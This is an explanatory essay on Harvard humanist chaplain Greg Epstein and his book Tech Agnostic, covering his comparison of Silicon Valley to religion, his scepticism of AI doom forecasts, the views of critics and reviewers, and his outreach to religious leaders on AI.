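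A growing number of nones doesn't guarantee Epstein a larger audience either. The Week's *Harvard's new chaplain is an atheist. Is that a contradiction?* argued that his humanism seems to appeal most to people who grew up in demanding religious communities and no longer accept all of their teachings. Adelle Goldenberg, one of the students in the Times story, fits that description. She grew up among Hasidic Jews in Brooklyn, applied to Harvard in secret and found in Epstein something close to a secular rabbi. A few students in a newspaper story aren't enough to show that the pattern is general, but if The Week is right, fewer people may look for a humanist chaplain as more Americans grow up without a religion.

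## Why did Epstein turn to technology, and what does Epstein say about AI?

When Harvard's chaplains elected Epstein in 2021, he had already been writing a book on technology for about two years. The idea grew out of doubts about his own work. As a rabbinical student, he had imagined congregations as a way to give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together. In 2017, as Epstein recalls in *Is Technology Worthy of Our Faith?*, Mark Zuckerberg gave Facebook a new mission statement in almost the same words. By then Epstein was no longer sure he wanted to spend his energy on a congregation, and he closed the Humanist Hub the following year.

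Also in 2018, MIT invited Epstein to become its humanist chaplain. He writes that this was when it first occurred to him that Silicon Valley had overtaken religion as the world's largest force, both economically and in shaping people's views of what it means to be human. He later asked Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, about a similar claim by the historian Mar Hicks. Furman said it "seems true," which is an informed impression rather than a measurement.

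Epstein's first book, *Good Without God*, suggests a problem with the comparison to Facebook. It says that a band's fans are not a community because they rarely help one another live well. By that standard, much of social media isn't a community either. Technology may have taken the time and attention that people once gave to congregations without doing much of what congregations did for them.

The MIT job gave him a practical reason to study the industry. According to an Atlantic article that the Secular Coalition for America reprinted as *MIT Now Has a Humanist Chaplain to Help Students* (2018), he saw the role as key to helping would-be entrepreneurs think through the ethics of their work. Some of the most powerful companies began with one young person's daydream, so a chaplain at MIT might reach founders before they start their companies. He planned conversations about technology that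 would sometimes include the campus's religious groups. He also held the title of "convener" for ethical life at MIT, according to Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Gregory Martin Epstein*.

In 2019 the technology news site TechCrunch made Epstein its first "ethicist in residence," a position he held for 18 months. According to his Aspen Ideas Festival speaker profile, the role focused on technologies and companies that were changing the definition of what it means to be human, "often in troubling ways."

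Epstein's work as a chaplain shaped what he noticed about technologists. In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"* (2024), he described young people who had been richly rewarded for innovation but were still unhappy. He called this "the drama of the gifted technologist," after a book by the psychologist Alice Miller about children who learn that their whole worth lies in being exceptional. Such people might well promise that their inventions will save the world, since anything less would feel like failure. But people who seek out a chaplain are probably more troubled than most of their classmates, so Epstein's impression may not hold for technologists in general.

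### In what sense is technology a religion?

MIT Press published *Tech Agnostic* in October 2024. In *Salvation, Abundance, Apocalypse*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Epstein about the book just after that year's US election. Epstein himself raised the question of whether he was literally calling tech the world's most powerful religion or whether the book was one long metaphor, and he said it was both.

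A few of Epstein's examples are literally religious. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an excerpt adapted from his book, describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authorities for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Levandowski closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. In 2023 he announced a revival that he said involved a couple thousand people. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who expects a "singularity," the moment when machine intelligence transforms human life. Cannon considers this and the Christian resurrection of the dead "the same thing."

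These groups are tiny, and Epstein calls Levandowski "a sort of ridiculous character." His main claim is about what technology does in people's lives. His teachers had taught him to see religion as the most powerful social technology ever created, and he thinks tech now deserves that description. He finds the word "industry" inadequate for tech because every industry of any size now depends on it. He answers the objection that he is really describing capitalism by saying that "tech ate capitalism."

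That reply makes his subject very broad. A hospital's billing software and a startup that promises immortality both count as tech, but only the startup offers anything like an afterlife. Most of Epstein's best evidence comes from a much smaller group of founders, investors and writers, and shows more about what they believe than about what a billion users do.

Some of what these technologists believe is certainly strange. Epstein distinguishes a religion's theology, its grand story, from its doctrines, the specific beliefs that go with the story. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked at Google, expects people to upload themselves to computers and in effect end death, which he says will make life meaningful. When Epstein asked whether it hadn't been meaningful already, Kurzweil thought about it and said maybe it had been "somewhat meaningful." The investor Marc Andreessen has written that slowing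 AI down will cause preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder." Epstein also hears the biblical "be fruitful and multiply" when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that "abundance is our birthright." That parallel is much looser, because many people promise prosperity without drawing on Genesis.

Epstein's example of a ritual is phone use. He calls the phone a "stained-glass black mirror altar" before which people bow a couple hundred times a day. Aza Raskin and Daniel Barcay, who interviewed him on their podcast, weren't convinced. Raskin called phone use a compulsion, and Barcay said that it felt nothing like contemplation. Epstein answered that prayer and scrolling can both be ways to escape from stress. But so can alcohol and sleep, so this doesn't make scrolling a ritual.

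The parallel with religious hierarchy depends less on how one defines religion. In *Book Review*, written for The Arts Fuse, Gralla considers the chapter on hierarchy particularly apt. Epstein reports there that more than 83 percent of tech executives are white, that 80 percent are men, and that white men control 93 percent of venture capital. Most programmers were women when employers regarded coding as similar to secretarial work and paid accordingly, but men took over as the money and prestige grew. Epstein argues that hierarchies in both tech and religion arose to make life easier for some people by making it harder for others. However, one could accept this history and still consider it ordinary discrimination in a profitable business.

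### Why agnosticism instead of rejection?

Epstein doesn't believe in God, but he calls himself only an agnostic about tech. His reason comes partly from the critic Neil Postman, who compared technology with religion in 1992 but pointed out that planes and penicillin work, unlike prayers. Rejecting technology the way an atheist rejects God would mean ignoring its many successes. Tech agnosticism means withholding faith from a technology until it has shown its worth. Epstein often can't say in advance whether a product will do much good, and he thinks people who love technology can still doubt particular claims about it.

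Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he used to think of agnostics as people who can't make up their minds. The writer Lesley Hazleton persuaded him that there is joy in admitting that not everything is knowable.

Epstein writes in the book's subtitle that tech "desperately needs a reformation," and he takes as his models people who stayed in their religions to improve them, such as Martin Luther King Jr. and the members of Rabbis for Human Rights. He treats whistleblowers, labor activists and gig workers as their equivalents in tech. Payton Croskey, one of the youngest reformers he interviewed, had recently graduated from Princeton when they spoke. She imagines an "augmented undercommons" where people who refuse technological surveillance could live freely. Epstein doesn't think she is about to build such a place, but her ability to imagine an alternative to Silicon Valley gave him hope.

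Epstein took much the same attitude toward religion in *Good Without God*, where he was willing to keep any precept that helps people live well. He also differs from writers who want to abolish the industry. He told Hendrix he wouldn't know how to write a book in favor of smashing all the computers.

### AI doom as a sermon about hell

AI doom is the forecast that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity. Epstein begins his argument about it with a claim about preachers. He argues that people hate to gamble on missing heaven or ending up in hell, so they may accept a theology they would otherwise question. A preacher who describes the danger and also offers the only escape gains a great deal of power over them.

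He then argues that AI forecasts can work the same way. His example comes from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. According to Epstein, the organization's website gives a 10 percent chance that AI beyond human control will wipe out humanity this century. He asks why people wouldn't follow someone who tells them that they are on the edge of a precipice and that only the speaker can save them. He concludes that such forecasts deserve the same doubt that people give to sermons. In Closer To Truth's *Five Questions with Greg Epstein* (2024), he said he would have people start from skepticism about predictions of either "AI Heaven, or Hell."

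The philosopher Toby Ord gave about the same 10 percent figure in *The Precipice* (2020), a book Epstein mentions alongside the number, but Ord was estimating the chance of an *existential catastrophe* from AI over the next hundred years. That includes extinction and any other outcome that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, so Epstein's wording is somewhat stronger than Ord's. Ord also offered the number as a rough personal judgment. There are no past cases from which to calculate it, which is a better reason to doubt its precision than its resemblance to a sermon.

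The comparison with hell fails in an important way. Hell is for sinners or unbelievers, and a convert can escape it, but joining the people who predict that AI will kill everyone wouldn't save anyone if they were right. One of Epstein's examples does fit the religious pattern closely, including the threat to unbelievers. In 2010 a user named Roko posted a thought experiment on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, about a future AI that would torture people who had heard of it and failed to help create it. Epstein calls this "AI hell." But LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, eventually banned discussion of it, which someone trying to recruit people through fear would have had little reason to do. The ordinary case for AI risk also doesn't depend on an AI that would punish people for failing to help it.

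A more basic objection is that a forecast can sound religious and still be true. A forecaster's motives are a reason to check the forecast carefully, but that still requires looking at the evidence about AI. Barcay made this point to Epstein twice. He first said that the people making huge claims might be right, and that talk of gods could hide the work needed to design the technology well. Later he said that it is hard to call a claim distorted just because it is grand.

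Epstein doesn't say that the forecasts are false. He told Hendrix that he doesn't know which tech prophecies will turn out to be true, and he conceded on the podcast that tech, unlike certain religions, has a "non-zero chance" of actually causing an apocalypse. A 10 percent forecast allows that the disaster probably won't happen, so saying "I don't know" doesn't contradict it. People also insure their houses without knowing whether there will be a fire. Epstein wants "a willingness to go slower" in most cases, as do many people who fear AI doom.

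Epstein replied to Barcay that fixating on the distant future draws attention away from present problems. He said that data centers were using perhaps 20 percent of the water in one small area near Mexico City, where farmers were running short. He also doubted that there was enough evidence that AI would transform everything. AI has since become far more capable, and by late 2026 that doubt was hard to maintain. Greater capability also weakens one reason for dismissing AI doom, the belief that machines would never be powerful enough to threaten humanity, but it doesn't settle whether people can control them.

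### Chris Gilliard's Detroit

Epstein raised the question of apocalypse with Chris Gilliard, a privacy researcher in Detroit who is well known for comparing tech leaders to comic-book supervillains. Gilliard guards his privacy so closely that he agreed to a two-day visit only after Epstein arranged for the two of them to interview Gilliard's favorite comic-book artist, Jim Starlin.

Detroit has a network of surveillance cameras called Project Green Light. In Epstein's account, thousands of cameras watch residents so that white suburbanites can feel safe coming in for shopping and sports, while the city does nothing to improve the conditions that lead to crime. He asked Gilliard whether everyone else faced the same future. Gilliard replied that the tech apocalypse was already here, "just unevenly distributed."

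This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology does harm only once a superintelligent machine appears, but a weaker answer to the forecast of doom, because Gilliard and Ord use different standards for a catastrophe. Surveillance can ruin lives in Detroit today without changing the probability of extinction. Epstein's complaint about distraction is strongest where the two concerns compete for money and attention. But a society can regulate police cameras and test dangerous AI systems at the same time, and some rules, such as outside inspection of powerful companies, could help with both.

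### What reviewers said

Reviewers disagreed about whether Epstein's comparison of technology with religion works. In its review of *Tech Agnostic*, Kirkus Reviews found the ideas interesting but the case "not really persuasive," with many tenuous connections, though it welcomed Epstein's appeal to put screens aside. In *Tech Agnostic book review*, Graeff, who studies technology as a social system, gave the book three stars out of five. He thought that scholars in his field often miss the importance of belief and that the comparison with religion helps correct this. The book also persuaded him to call himself a tech agnostic. But he learned nothing new about the tech industry's ethical failings and thought the main argument could have fit in an essay.

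Gralla accepted Epstein's diagnosis but rejected his remedies as "bland, vague, and toothless." Epstein recommends flattening tech's hierarchies without explaining how, and urges readers to "be a human in a tech-first world." Gralla compared this to 1960s Catholics hoping that guitars at Mass would help reform the Church. Gralla wrote that tech is a hard-nosed business that only strict regulation and aggressive prosecutors can restrain.

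On that last point, Epstein and Gralla are closer than the review suggests. Epstein told Hendrix that there need to be "real guardrails," real regulations and a breakup of the biggest powers in tech. He didn't say which companies to break up or what the rules should require, so the charge of vagueness still has merit. The religious comparison may explain why people trust a company too much, but it doesn't help much with those details, because a regulator deciding whether to split up that company needs evidence about its market power.

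After Epstein left the podcast, Raskin said the conversation had been a little too dismissive of what AI can do, and Barcay agreed. They shared Epstein's worry about grandiosity but expected AI to change the world more than social media had.

### Talking to religious leaders

Since the book came out, Epstein has put much of his effort into involving religious communities in the debate over technology. In April 2025 Harvard Divinity School posted *Humanity Meets AI Symposium* (2025), a recording that includes him on a panel about AI and religion. That October he spoke at a conference in New York, where he likened the push for AI adoption to "a holy war." Religion News Service's *Faith in the age of algorithms* (2025) also quotes his complaint about a "humanity deficit," by which he means that people have put their best abilities into technology instead of caring for one another. He told the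 religious leaders at the conference that they were uniquely qualified to address it.

A series of dialogues with religious, spiritual and ethical leaders about Silicon Valley's role in society began that fall. According to the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's institute for the study of the internet and society, the project's premise is that people can make useful technology without worshipping it. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar, funds the project. This fits Epstein's preference for reform from within, but it also means that money made in tech is funding a critique of tech's power.

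Epstein became an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center in late 2025. In the center's *Aparna Balagopalan & Greg M. Epstein Q&A*, he called tech one of the defining moral issues of the time. He said the students he advises mostly ask where their lives will fit in a world they can't predict. When the interviewer asked what a better authority in tech would look like, he said there was no one model and called for many connected leaders, including clergy, artists, social workers and labor activists, rather than a single savior. He is also affiliated with Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, and plans to work there with academics, journalists and people in popular culture on interfaith dialogue about AI. He is writing a graphic novel series on some of the same themes.

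In 2024 Epstein told Publishers Weekly that he wanted Silicon Valley's emerging leaders to talk with people who sincerely preach that God is love. Some AI companies have since begun to consult religious thinkers. About 15 of them met Anthropic in late March 2026 to discuss how to teach a chatbot to be good, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. A few weeks later, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met leaders from several religions in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, which the Associated Press (2026) described as a discussion of how to build morality and ethics into the technology. Such conversations could improve how a chatbot treats its users, but Epstein's demands for regulation and breakups also concern how much power the companies should have.
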